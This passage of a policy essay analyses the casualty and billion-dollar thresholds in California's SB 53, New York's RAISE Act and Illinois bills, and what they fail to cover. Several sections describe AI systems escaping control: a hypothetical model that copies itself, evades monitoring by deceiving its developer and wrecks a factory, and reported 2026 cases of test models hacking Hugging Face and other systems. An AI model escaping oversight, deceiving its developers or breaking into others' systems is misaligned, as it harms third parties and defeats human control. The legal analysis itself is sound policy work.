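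Some opponents of SB 1047 made a similar point about its figure of 500 million dollars, which the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 seems to have exceeded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, replied that the example also shows that losses on this scale really happen. He is right, but he doesn't answer the complaint about the word "catastrophe". Few people would use it for a few days of cancelled flights and crashed computers, even if they cost several billion dollars.

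The word matters less in court, because judges apply the statute's definition. But a company that uses the word in its everyday sense can still break the law. Suppose a chief executive announces that her company's new model poses "no catastrophic risk", meaning that it cannot end civilisation, although the company's tests show that it could help a terrorist injure sixty people. Even if her statement is true in ordinary English, it may be false under SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect her, but she would be unwise to rely on it.

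A different term would solve most of this problem. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act called their thresholds "critical harm", which doesn't suggest the end of the world. California could have kept that term without changing any legal duties.

### The objection that they are too high

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes both states' thresholds as high. Bauer-Kahan similarly complained that a hundred "seems like a lot", and Mother Jones called the threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill "alarming".

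A strong argument for a lower threshold is that regulators would learn faster if they also heard about small accidents, which are more common than large ones and often have the same causes. Nobody has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to say how much more common the small ones would be. But if they followed the pattern that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events, a threshold of five victims would cover five or six cases for every one above fifty.

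Weather researchers have had the same difficulty. Members of the American Meteorological Society suggested including smaller events in the disaster database to give a fuller picture of the danger, and Climate Central planned to add those that cost as little as 100 million dollars.

The main duties in SB 53 apply before anyone is hurt, which is why Wharton describes the law as acting in advance. One version of the objection misunderstands this. Newsom accepted the need to act early even when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, a passage the California State Assembly quoted in its July 2025 analysis.

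The misunderstanding would have been closer to the truth under SB 1047, because the final amendments let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) criticises that change for greatly weakening the bill. Mowshowitz supported the bill but also acknowledged that a penalty might come too late. A lower damage figure would have done little to fix this, because the problem came from the rule about when the state could sue.

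The objection is much stronger against SB 53's reporting rules. The Center for AI Safety says incident reports are supposed to let governments step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe. But when a person misuses a model, SB 53 usually requires a report only after more than fifty people have died or been seriously injured, which is too late to do that. Officials would have good reason to want a report of a poisoning that killed thirty people, since the poisoner or a copycat might try again with the same model.

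### A definition and a trigger

The figures can be defended as a sensible floor because the laws mostly require disclosure. If the threshold is a little too low, a company writes a few more pages, but if it is too high, the company may leave a deadly attack out of its plans. The second mistake risks lives, so it makes sense to choose the lower figure.

Prominent supporters of SB 53 praised its disclosure requirements rather than its casualty and dollar thresholds. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, and Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media called the bill "a triumph for transparency and trust". Their argument would apply equally to a bill with a casualty threshold of forty or a hundred.

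Critics of the duty don't pay much attention to the figures either. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in November 2025 that a large company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it did essentially nothing about these risks because it thought them unimportant. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which at that point still prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, although its casualty threshold was higher than SB 53's, at 100 people.

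That preference makes sense, because a threshold that is too low for one purpose can be too high for another.

| What the threshold decides | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| What people call a catastrophe | The word loses its force | People play down serious disasters |
| What a developer must plan for and disclose | Longer documents, with less attention to the worst risks | Developers may ignore attacks that could kill dozens |
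| What a developer must report afterwards | Officials may receive more reports than they can study | Officials may not hear about a deadly attack |
| Which models a developer may not release | Useful products stay off the market | Dangerous products go on sale |

The thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars are easiest to defend for planning and disclosure, where the duty is light and a developer has to imagine the harm in advance. They are harder to defend as a definition of catastrophe. They are hardest to defend as a trigger for reporting misuse, because a report about twenty deaths is a small burden on a company and could help prevent the next attack. A legislature can use different tests of severity for different duties, as the European Union does for chemical accidents.

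## What happens just below and just above the line?

Any fixed figure in a law creates a cliff effect, a sudden change in legal consequences when harm passes the figure by a small amount. How much this matters depends on which consequences change. In SB 53, the change is mainly a duty to send the state a confidential report. An Illinois bill would have tied protection from lawsuits, which is far more valuable, to the same billion-dollar figure.

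### Nine hundred million dollars and no injuries

Suppose a frontier model that is already on the market escapes control while its developer is running it as an agent on the company's own servers. It copies itself to rented computers, breaks into the control system of an empty chip factory and ruins machines worth $900 million. Nobody is hurt. The harm comes from a single incident, evading control is listed conduct, and the machines are clearly property. The harm falls short of the threshold only because the dollar damage is too low.

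Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, loss of control and theft of the weights, require death or bodily injury, so neither covers a model that wrecks a factory without hurting anyone. The deception category might cover it, because wrecking the factory arguably shows a materially increased risk of worse harm. But that category wouldn't apply if the model escaped through a software flaw without deceiving anybody.

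The remaining kind is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", in the words of the California State Assembly analysis. A lawyer for the state could argue that this covers the factory. The phrase doesn't repeat the figures, and a risk can materialise without causing all the harm that was feared. If engineers warn that a dam may burst and flood 5,000 homes, and it bursts and floods 2,000, most people would say the danger had materialised. The developer may have known before the escape that its model could cause several billion dollars of damage. Courts must also read SB 53 liberally, and the state has an interest in hearing about escaped models.

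The developer would answer that the figure is part of the definition. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above a billion dollars, so it materialises only when harm of that size occurs. If less harm were enough, the rule that a loss of control is reportable only when it causes death or injury would have little effect, because most damage by a dangerous escaped model would be reportable anyway. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that damaged only property, but the legislature removed those words. The developer has the better argument, so it could probably lawfully decline to report.

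| What the escaped model does | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys $900 million of property, hurts nobody | Probably not | No injury, and damage below the figure |
| The same, after deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring | Probably | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Destroys $900 million of property, and a guard breaks a wrist | Yes | Loss of control causing bodily injury |
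| Destroys $50,000 of property, and a guard breaks a wrist | Yes | Loss of control causing bodily injury |
| Destroys $1.1 billion of property, hurts nobody | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable | Harm above the damage figure |

Crossing the line makes little difference to the company. The penalty for failing to send the report is at most a million dollars, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the act gives victims no private right of action, so they cannot sue over the failure. The line matters more to the state, which may not learn of a model's role in an incident that falls below it. The factory's owner would call the police, but the developer may be the only one whose logs show that a model did it. The duty to warn an authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life applies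 only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover this case. Officials might still find out from a whistleblower, or from the developer's next quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

Timing makes the line harder to apply. A California developer has 15 days to report, but the loss may take a year to establish, as it did for Change Healthcare. SB 53 does not specify what a developer should do if its estimate is $900 million on day 15 and $1.2 billion six months later. If the 15 days start only when the harm crosses the threshold, as they probably would for injuries that appear slowly, the report will come too late to help much in an emergency.

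### The first test came from small losses

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the event, although SB 53 did not require it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law also did not cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

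Nobody has published a loss near $1 billion for these incidents, so lowering the damage threshold to $500 million would have changed nothing. The incidents went unreported to the state because they harmed computer systems and data, and SB 53 has no small-scale category for that kind of harm. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. A spokesperson for the governor responded in an email to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

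### Illinois SB 3444, a shield for the largest disasters

In the three enacted laws a developer's duties increase once harm or risk passes the line. Illinois SB 3444 would have made its liability disappear there. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on February 4, 2026, and its text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least a billion dollars of "damages to rights in property", that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come through one of two routes:

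- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it, including crimes of negligence.

A developer would not have been liable for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarise the company's tests, thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security, monitoring and criteria for reassessing a model. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these, and it let companies redact trade secrets. Neither publication requirement applied if the developer foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar manner.

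A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill also counted compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with its own terms, so a company that followed SB 53 might have gained the Illinois shield without further work. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

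In the ruined factory example, the developer would have been better off if the damage had been greater. With 900 million dollars of damage, the owner could sue the developer for negligence and might recover the full amount. If the model had destroyed another 100 million dollars' worth of machines, the damage would have reached the 1 billion dollar threshold, and the owner could have recovered nothing without proving recklessness or intent.

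In that lawsuit, the defendant would also have argued for a high estimate of the loss and the victim for a low one, the reverse of their usual positions. SB 3444 had no single-incident rule, so the developer could have tried to add separate events together to reach 100 people.

The bill therefore did the opposite of the Price-Anderson rules for nuclear accidents, under which companies give up certain defences after a sufficiently serious release. Price-Anderson caps the industry's total liability, but it also requires insurance and a shared fund to pay victims, whereas SB 3444 offered victims no fund.

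### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI testified in support of the bill in the spring of 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company told Wired the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting the technology reach people and businesses. OpenAI presented state laws as steps towards a national framework. There is a respectable argument for limiting liability in some form, since a company that fears ruin from an unforeseeable misuse may keep a useful product from the public. That argument supports a cap or compulsory insurance better than a complete shield.

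Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors agreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind at all, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would gain near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

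In a Wired article excerpted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project gave the bill a slim chance of passing. He cited his group's poll, in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An advocacy group's question about "exempting" companies will tend to produce a high number, but only a very biased question would turn a majority into 90 percent.

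By May OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability safe harbor, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach, and had been "silent" on liability, which some people took as endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the bill's main provision and the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

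SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline four times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead endorsed SB 315, which the governor signed in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

### Do people really steer around legal lines?

Economists have good evidence that companies respond to thresholds. In France many labour rules begin at 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more French firms just below 50 employees than just above, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Companies can also cluster below a threshold that brings only closer scrutiny. Spain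 has a special tax unit that more closely monitors companies with more than six million euros of revenue, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that companies clustered just below that amount.

Those firms know their headcount or revenue, largely control it, and face the threshold every year. An AI developer doesn't choose how many people a terrorist poisons. Disasters are also too rare, and frontier developers too few, for anyone to look for a suspicious cluster at 49 victims. The studies apply best to the thresholds that decide which companies the laws cover, 500 million dollars of revenue and 10^26 operations, because a company can plan around both. For the severity threshold, they mostly support a narrower worry, that people will adjust the count rather than the harm.

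**Describing a scenario as below the line.** A developer that predicts 40 victims instead of 60 can leave the scenario out of its framework, and as the concert hall example showed, either number may be defensible. No public evidence shows that a developer has lowered a forecast for this reason, and most companies would set the same capability thresholds with either number. Such evidence would most likely be in the unredacted documents that developers must keep for five years.

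**Splitting one event into several.** The single-incident rule gives a developer a reason to treat a run of thefts as thousands of separate crimes. Nobody has yet had to make that claim under the AI laws, but people do divide things to stay below a threshold. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) found that Japanese companies clustered below the sales limit for a simplified consumption tax, as one would expect if large firms had split themselves into small ones. SB 53 guards against this kind of splitting by including affiliates when it measures a developer's revenue, but it has no comparable rule for incidents.

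The strongest evidence from outside AI concerns misreporting near a threshold. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, attributed much of the clustering of French firms just below regulatory size thresholds to firms that reported fewer workers than they had. From 2004, China gave provinces annual ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding them could harm officials' careers. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp drop in the number of reported totals just above the ceilings, which suggests manipulation. Estimates of cyber losses leave much more room for manipulation than death counts, since honest estimates of the same attack can differ several times over. A developer could stay below a billion dollars by choosing the lowest estimate that a competent expert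 would sign.

A law about catastrophes gives a company with limited staff a reason to test for mass-casualty threats, such as pathogens, instead of smaller harms. Companies do concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they chose those subjects in their voluntary policies before SB 53 existed, so the law's thresholds cannot have caused the choice. Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies also cover some smaller harms. There is therefore no direct evidence that the laws have narrowed testing. Comparing the tests in companies' reports from before and after January 2026 would help show whether they have, although the models also changed over that period.

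All these temptations depend on how much the legal consequences change at the line. Under SB 53, a developer that manipulates its estimate avoids a confidential report but risks a penalty for a false statement, which is a poor trade for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Fear of embarrassment and later lawsuits might strengthen the temptation. It would be far stronger under Anthropic's proposed federal bill, where a court could halt a model, and stronger still under a shield like SB 3444's.

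### Tiers, near misses and rising penalties

Graded tiers replace one large step with several small ones, as China's accident rules and the EU's chemical rules do in different ways. A state might require a short report for any loss of control that damages property, a public summary above 50 million dollars and an independent investigation above a billion. The ruined factory would then require a report and a summary, and the dispute over the last 100 million dollars would affect only whether there is an investigation. But each tier adds another line to argue about, and somebody has to classify an event early, when casualty and damage figures are least reliable.

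A duty to report near misses does not depend on a final loss estimate. New York's original RAISE Act required reports of incidents such as a model acting on its own or a theft of weights, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasts this with California's law, which limited reports of hacking to cases of physical harm. The factory would have qualified under New York's original act, and the Hugging Face hack probably would have too. The 2026 amendments replaced New York's approach with California's.

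OpenAI has since asked California to move part of the way back. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The test has no casualty or dollar threshold. But it would miss an escaped model that destroyed a factory without compromising confidential information, and a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report anything to the state.

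The usual objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports to handle. American aviation manages the volume with a confidential system, run by NASA, that receives about a hundred thousand reports a year and gives pilots some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. Volume should be a smaller problem for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, although their agents may produce many minor failures. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices that California must make early, and urges the state to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

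Penalties that rise with harm would remove the sudden jump at the threshold. Ordinary negligence law already works this way. A developer that carelessly causes 900 million dollars of damage owes 900 million dollars, and each additional dollar of damage adds a dollar to what it owes. Legislators could apply the idea to reporting by setting the penalty for concealment at, say, one percent of the harm. Concealing 900 million dollars of damage would then cost nine million dollars instead of nothing. But the penalty would depend on the loss estimate in every case, so people would dispute the estimate in all cases instead of only the few near the threshold.

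A single line has advantages over these schemes. Companies can learn it quickly, three states can share it, and officials have no discretion to favour anybody. Few events will fall close to it. If losses follow the pattern that Henderson and colleagues found in cyber insurance claims, for every hundred events above a billion dollars there would be only about eight between 900 million and a billion, and nearly 3,000 between ten million and a billion.

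Those proportions suggest that critics should worry less about the sharp cutoff than about how high the threshold is. Adding tiers just below a billion dollars would catch very few extra events. Making any loss of control reportable when it damages property or breaks into somebody else's systems would catch far more, without requiring a new figure.

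## Do fixed figures keep their value over time?

As prices rise, smaller disasters will exceed the billion-dollar damage threshold, but the casualty threshold is unaffected. SB 1047 included a formula to adjust its damage figure for inflation. The enacted laws do not, and no agency in California or New York appears to have the power to update the figure.

### What inflation does to a billion dollars

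The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have adjusted its 500 million dollar damage threshold every year from January 2026, using California's consumer price index for urban households and rounding to the nearest hundred dollars. After a year of 3 percent inflation, the threshold would have risen automatically to 515 million dollars. The same formula would have applied to the training costs of 100 million and 10 million dollars that helped determine which models the bill covered.

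The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, has no clause adjusting its dollar figure for inflation. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 copied the definition with its fixed figure. California already had an inflation-adjusted threshold in its consumer privacy law, which covers companies above a revenue figure that the state updates every two years.

The future value of a fixed sum in today's money is the sum divided by (1 + inflation rate)^years. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in ten years ($1 billion / 1.03^10).

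| Yearly inflation | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $906 million | $820 million | $673 million | $552 million |
| 3 percent | $863 million | $744 million | $554 million | $412 million |
| 5 percent | $784 million | $614 million | $377 million | $231 million |

Suppose a model without human oversight attacks a chip factory and ruins machines worth $800 million. Today the damage would fall short of the threshold. If the price of the machines rises by 3 percent a year, the same attack ten years from now would cause $1.075 billion in damage and exceed it.

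Inflation would slowly increase the number of events above the threshold. If cyber losses follow the pattern that Henderson and colleagues found in insurance claims, a fall in the threshold's real value to $744 million would make about 24 percent more events qualify. A loss at least that large would happen once every 3.4 years instead of once every 4.2 years. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but after thirty years of 3 percent inflation, the number of qualifying events would nearly double.

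Inflation also brings the casualty and damage figures closer together. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, fifty deaths are valued at $710 million. If that value rises by 3 percent a year, they will be valued at $954 million after ten years and will pass the billion-dollar damage figure in the twelfth. The two figures would then roughly match, at least for deaths, without anyone having planned it.

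Inflation also erodes the other fixed sums in SB 53. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and inflation will gradually push smaller companies over that threshold. The maximum penalty of $1 million will lose value at the same rate. In ten years, the law may cover more companies and more kinds of disaster while punishing violations less severely.

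### Who can change the figures

The California Legislature let officials help decide which models and companies its AI bills would cover, but not how large a harm had to be to count. SB 1047 let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That power did not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, and covering less well-resourced developers would still have required new legislation.

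The Attorney General lost even this power because of industry opposition. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed the power's removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Senator Wiener told the committee that the Attorney General would no longer issue regulations and that the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the CalMatters transcript.

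The department's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The criteria it must consider include comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria suit a computing or revenue threshold but make little sense for a death toll, which suggests that the drafters did not mean the review to cover the severity of harm.

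| Text | Changes to the models or companies covered | Changes to the casualty and damage figures |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | An agency updates the computing threshold | A formula adjusts the dollars; otherwise the Legislature |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General redefines "large developer" | The Legislature |
| SB 53 as enacted | The Department of Technology recommends, and the Legislature decides | The Legislature, with no scheduled review |
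| Amended RAISE Act | The Department of Financial Services makes rules to implement the law | Probably only the legislature |

The first review is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed no filing, and no review appears to have been published by mid-November. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 1. The comment form, on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, has a heading for each of the three definitions and one for optional input, so anyone who wanted to argue about the fifty-person or billion-dollar threshold could do so only under optional input.

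The Legislature could still reconsider the figures on its own initiative, and it may soon reopen the act. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations for stronger AI rules, prepared with help from a separate group of experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for mandatory safety standards, broader incident reporting and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the group wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Neither account mentions a change to the casualty or damage figure. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and a bill that rewrites the reporting rules could easily add an inflation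 clause.

### Could New York's regulator adjust the definition?

New York's Department of Financial Services has more power than any California agency has under SB 53. Cooley describes the department's authority to make rules under the amended RAISE Act as broad, and notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements".

That authority probably doesn't extend to the figures, because an agency can't replace a number that the legislature wrote into the text. New York's courts have also been wary of agencies that make large policy choices under general powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted under a broadly worded law, because the choice belonged to the legislature. Deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe looks like the same kind of choice.

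The department might be able to get around a figure that is too high. It could leave the definition of catastrophic risk alone and try to use its power over reporting to make developers report any incident that causes more than, say, $300 million of damage. A company might challenge such a rule, but the department would have some basis for it in the text of the act. The department has no similar way around a figure that is too low. If inflation made a billion dollars an ordinary loss, the department could not excuse developers from a duty that the statute imposes.

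### What happened to older thresholds

Gas pipeline operators in the United States must report an accident to the federal government if it kills somebody, puts somebody in hospital, releases a large amount of gas or causes property damage above a set sum. From 1984 that sum was $50,000. By 2020 prices were about two and a half times as high, so an accident that would have cost roughly $20,000 in 1984 was enough to require a report. In 2021 the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, raised the figure to $122,000 and began adjusting it every year with consumer prices.

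The old figure had also made accident records harder to interpret. A rise in reports might mean that pipelines had become more dangerous, or only that repairs had become more expensive. The regulator avoids this problem in its statistics on "significant" accidents by applying a threshold of $50,000 in 1984 dollars to every year. California's Office of Emergency Services will have the same difficulty if it publishes yearly summaries of AI incidents, although so few incidents come near a billion dollars that the effect may take decades to notice.

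Dollar thresholds could be adjusted using an index other than consumer prices, and another index may work better. The Federal Railroad Administration adjusts its threshold for reporting train accidents using wages and equipment prices, since most of the cost of an accident is repairing track and trains. For a cyberattack, server prices and the wages of the engineers who restore the servers would be more relevant than consumer prices.

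In two other cases it is possible to see how many more events a frozen figure captured.

FEMA kept its disaster aid guideline at one dollar per resident until 1999, and later increases never made up for the inflation before then. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about a quarter of the disasters declared from 2004 to 2011 would not have met the guideline if it had risen with inflation from the start.

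A 1976 law required companies to notify the federal government of mergers worth more than about $15 million. That threshold did not change for over twenty years, and by 2000 the government was receiving almost 5,000 notices a year. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million from 2001 and provided for yearly adjustments from 2005. By 2002, notices had fallen to about 1,200 a year. A slump in mergers explains some of the fall, but the higher threshold clearly exempted many small deals.

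Inflation does not always make a law with a fixed dollar threshold cover more events. The dollar figures in the nuclear rules have not changed since 1968, while prices have risen about ninefold, yet the NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. One reason is that the rules also require a minimum release of radiation, and inflation does not affect a dose measured in rems. The AI laws have no such safeguard, so their definitions cover more events as inflation lowers the real value of their damage figures.

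A single AI incident that causes a billion dollars of damage is also much rarer than a merger or a flood. The merger law and the disaster guideline came to cover many more events because thousands of deals and storms were already close to the threshold. The erosion of California's figure will probably resemble the nuclear case for the first decade, unless AI makes large losses much more common. In that case, the losses themselves will be a bigger problem for regulators than inflation.

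### Should the figure be allowed to fall?

There is a reasonable case for not adjusting the damage figure for inflation. The figure is arguably too high already, at least as a trigger for reporting, and legislators rarely revisit a number once a law has passed. Inflation lowers its real value a little every year without a vote. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice the cost of planning for a $744 million disaster rather than a $1 billion one, and the public would have slightly more protection.

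Whether the public benefits as inflation erodes a fixed dollar threshold depends on what the law does when harm exceeds it. Under SB 53, a threshold that falls in real terms creates more duties. Under Illinois SB 3444, the failed liability shield, it would have taken away more victims' right to compensation every year. Legislators who copy the figure into a new law therefore can't assume that erosion will favour the public.

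Inflation would also lower the real value of the dollar threshold fastest in years when energy or rents became expensive, whether or not models had become more dangerous. It would leave the casualty threshold unchanged, so protection would improve against property damage but not against deaths and injuries. If legislators think a billion dollars is too high, they would do better to choose a lower figure and defend it.

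The committee's first analysis gives some reason to think the drafters did not want inflation to reduce the real value of the dollar figure. It described the July threshold as high, so that "only the most dire situations are captured". The September analysis omits that sentence, perhaps because the casualty figure had fallen to fifty by then. Nobody appears to have discussed inflation in either hearing, so the lack of an adjustment clause may be an oversight.

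There is a stronger case for having the Legislature make any change to these figures than for leaving it to inflation. Specialists can judge better than politicians how much computing power marks the frontier, and the answer may change within a year. But how many deaths or how much damage should oblige a company to act is a judgment about what the public will tolerate, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. Letting an agency change the figures every year would also invite yearly lobbying by the companies it regulates.

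The working group, however, advised that policymakers should be able to adapt thresholds. That advice came in a passage about which developers a law should cover, so it does not settle whether an agency should control the severity threshold. SB 53's findings also state that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but they do not address whether the figures for harm might need to change as well.

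An inflation formula avoids most of this conflict because the Legislature votes on it once and no official has discretion over the result afterwards. Objections to letting agencies set the figure therefore do not apply to SB 1047's formula.

A better objection to adjusting for inflation is that the states' thresholds might no longer match. If only California adjusted its figure, 3 percent annual inflation would raise it to $1.344 billion after ten years, while New York's and Illinois's stayed at $1 billion. A developer whose model caused $1.2 billion of damage would then have to report harm from a catastrophic risk in New York and Illinois but not in California. Most companies would probably plan for the lowest figure, so California would gain little from the adjustment. The states could avoid the problem by adopting the same formula together, as they adopted the same definition.

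## Which serious AI harms have no casualty or dollar measure?

Changing the casualty or dollar threshold, including by indexing the damage figure to inflation, would not cover harms that cause no serious injury or property loss. For example, a model can do great harm by making sexual pictures of a real teenager or helping a government track protesters. Other harms do kill people or cost them money, but they affect people one at a time, and the single-incident rule prevents anyone from adding them up. The thresholds also exclude near misses. In 2026 several developers found that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and SB 53 apparently did not require them to tell the state.

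### Harms to dignity, rights and power

In January 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI after people used its Grok model to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. A court might conceivably treat a victim's psychiatric illness as a serious injury. But making a picture is not among the conduct listed in SB 53, so the number of victims makes no difference.

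Discrimination is hard to see and measure. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applications, alleging that it discriminated against him by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, which Workday denies. Even if Mobley proves the claim, the wages that rejected applicants never earned probably do not count as lost property.

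In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for talk of protests in Western countries. The users claimed to be sending the results to Chinese authorities. Surveillance like this can frighten people out of speaking without causing injuries or property damage that a legal threshold could count.

Damage to an election may be impossible to prove. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily, so the video did not decide the result. If she had lost by a few hundred votes, nobody could have shown whether the video was the reason.

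Concentrated power is even harder to document, because the harm lies mostly in what a few companies or officials could do later. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it in deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is good evidence that money has concentrated, but not that either company has abused its position.

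*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Newsom's working group, discusses systemic risks that include monopoly, job losses and synthetic content, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. A proposed ballot initiative, *AI Worker Protection*, would make frontier companies prevent and pay for harms that include "democratic integrity threats" and "dangerous concentration of power". Nobody has proposed a sensible unit for concentration of power, but a legislature could set thresholds for some of the other harms. It could count the victims of deepfakes or the applicants whom a biased program rejected, much as the European Union counts person-hours without water.

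### Harms spread over many people

In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about recent deaths, including that of a 16-year-old Californian whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. In another case, a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including claims that it had coached people to kill themselves.

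Even hundreds of these deaths would not amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because they are separate events and encouraging suicide is not on the list of covered conduct. Another part of the act requires a report of any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes even one death. Because the act doesn't define that phrase, a lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that encourages self-harm after being trained never to do so. But that reading would make every harmful answer that broke a company's rules a loss of control. A court would probably find that the developer still had enough control because it could correct the chatbot or switch it off.

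SB 53 also does not require AI companies to report dangerous users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). California's 24-hour warning rule would not have applied to that case either.

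Petty fraud, like the suicides, can harm many people without any single incident reaching the threshold. In its August 2025 misuse report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude, among other models, to write messages for romance scams. If each victim lost $500, a single incident would need more than two million victims to exceed the $1 billion damage threshold. The people running the scams also supervise the model, so most such fraud falls outside the listed conduct, however large the losses.

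### Agents that entered other people's systems

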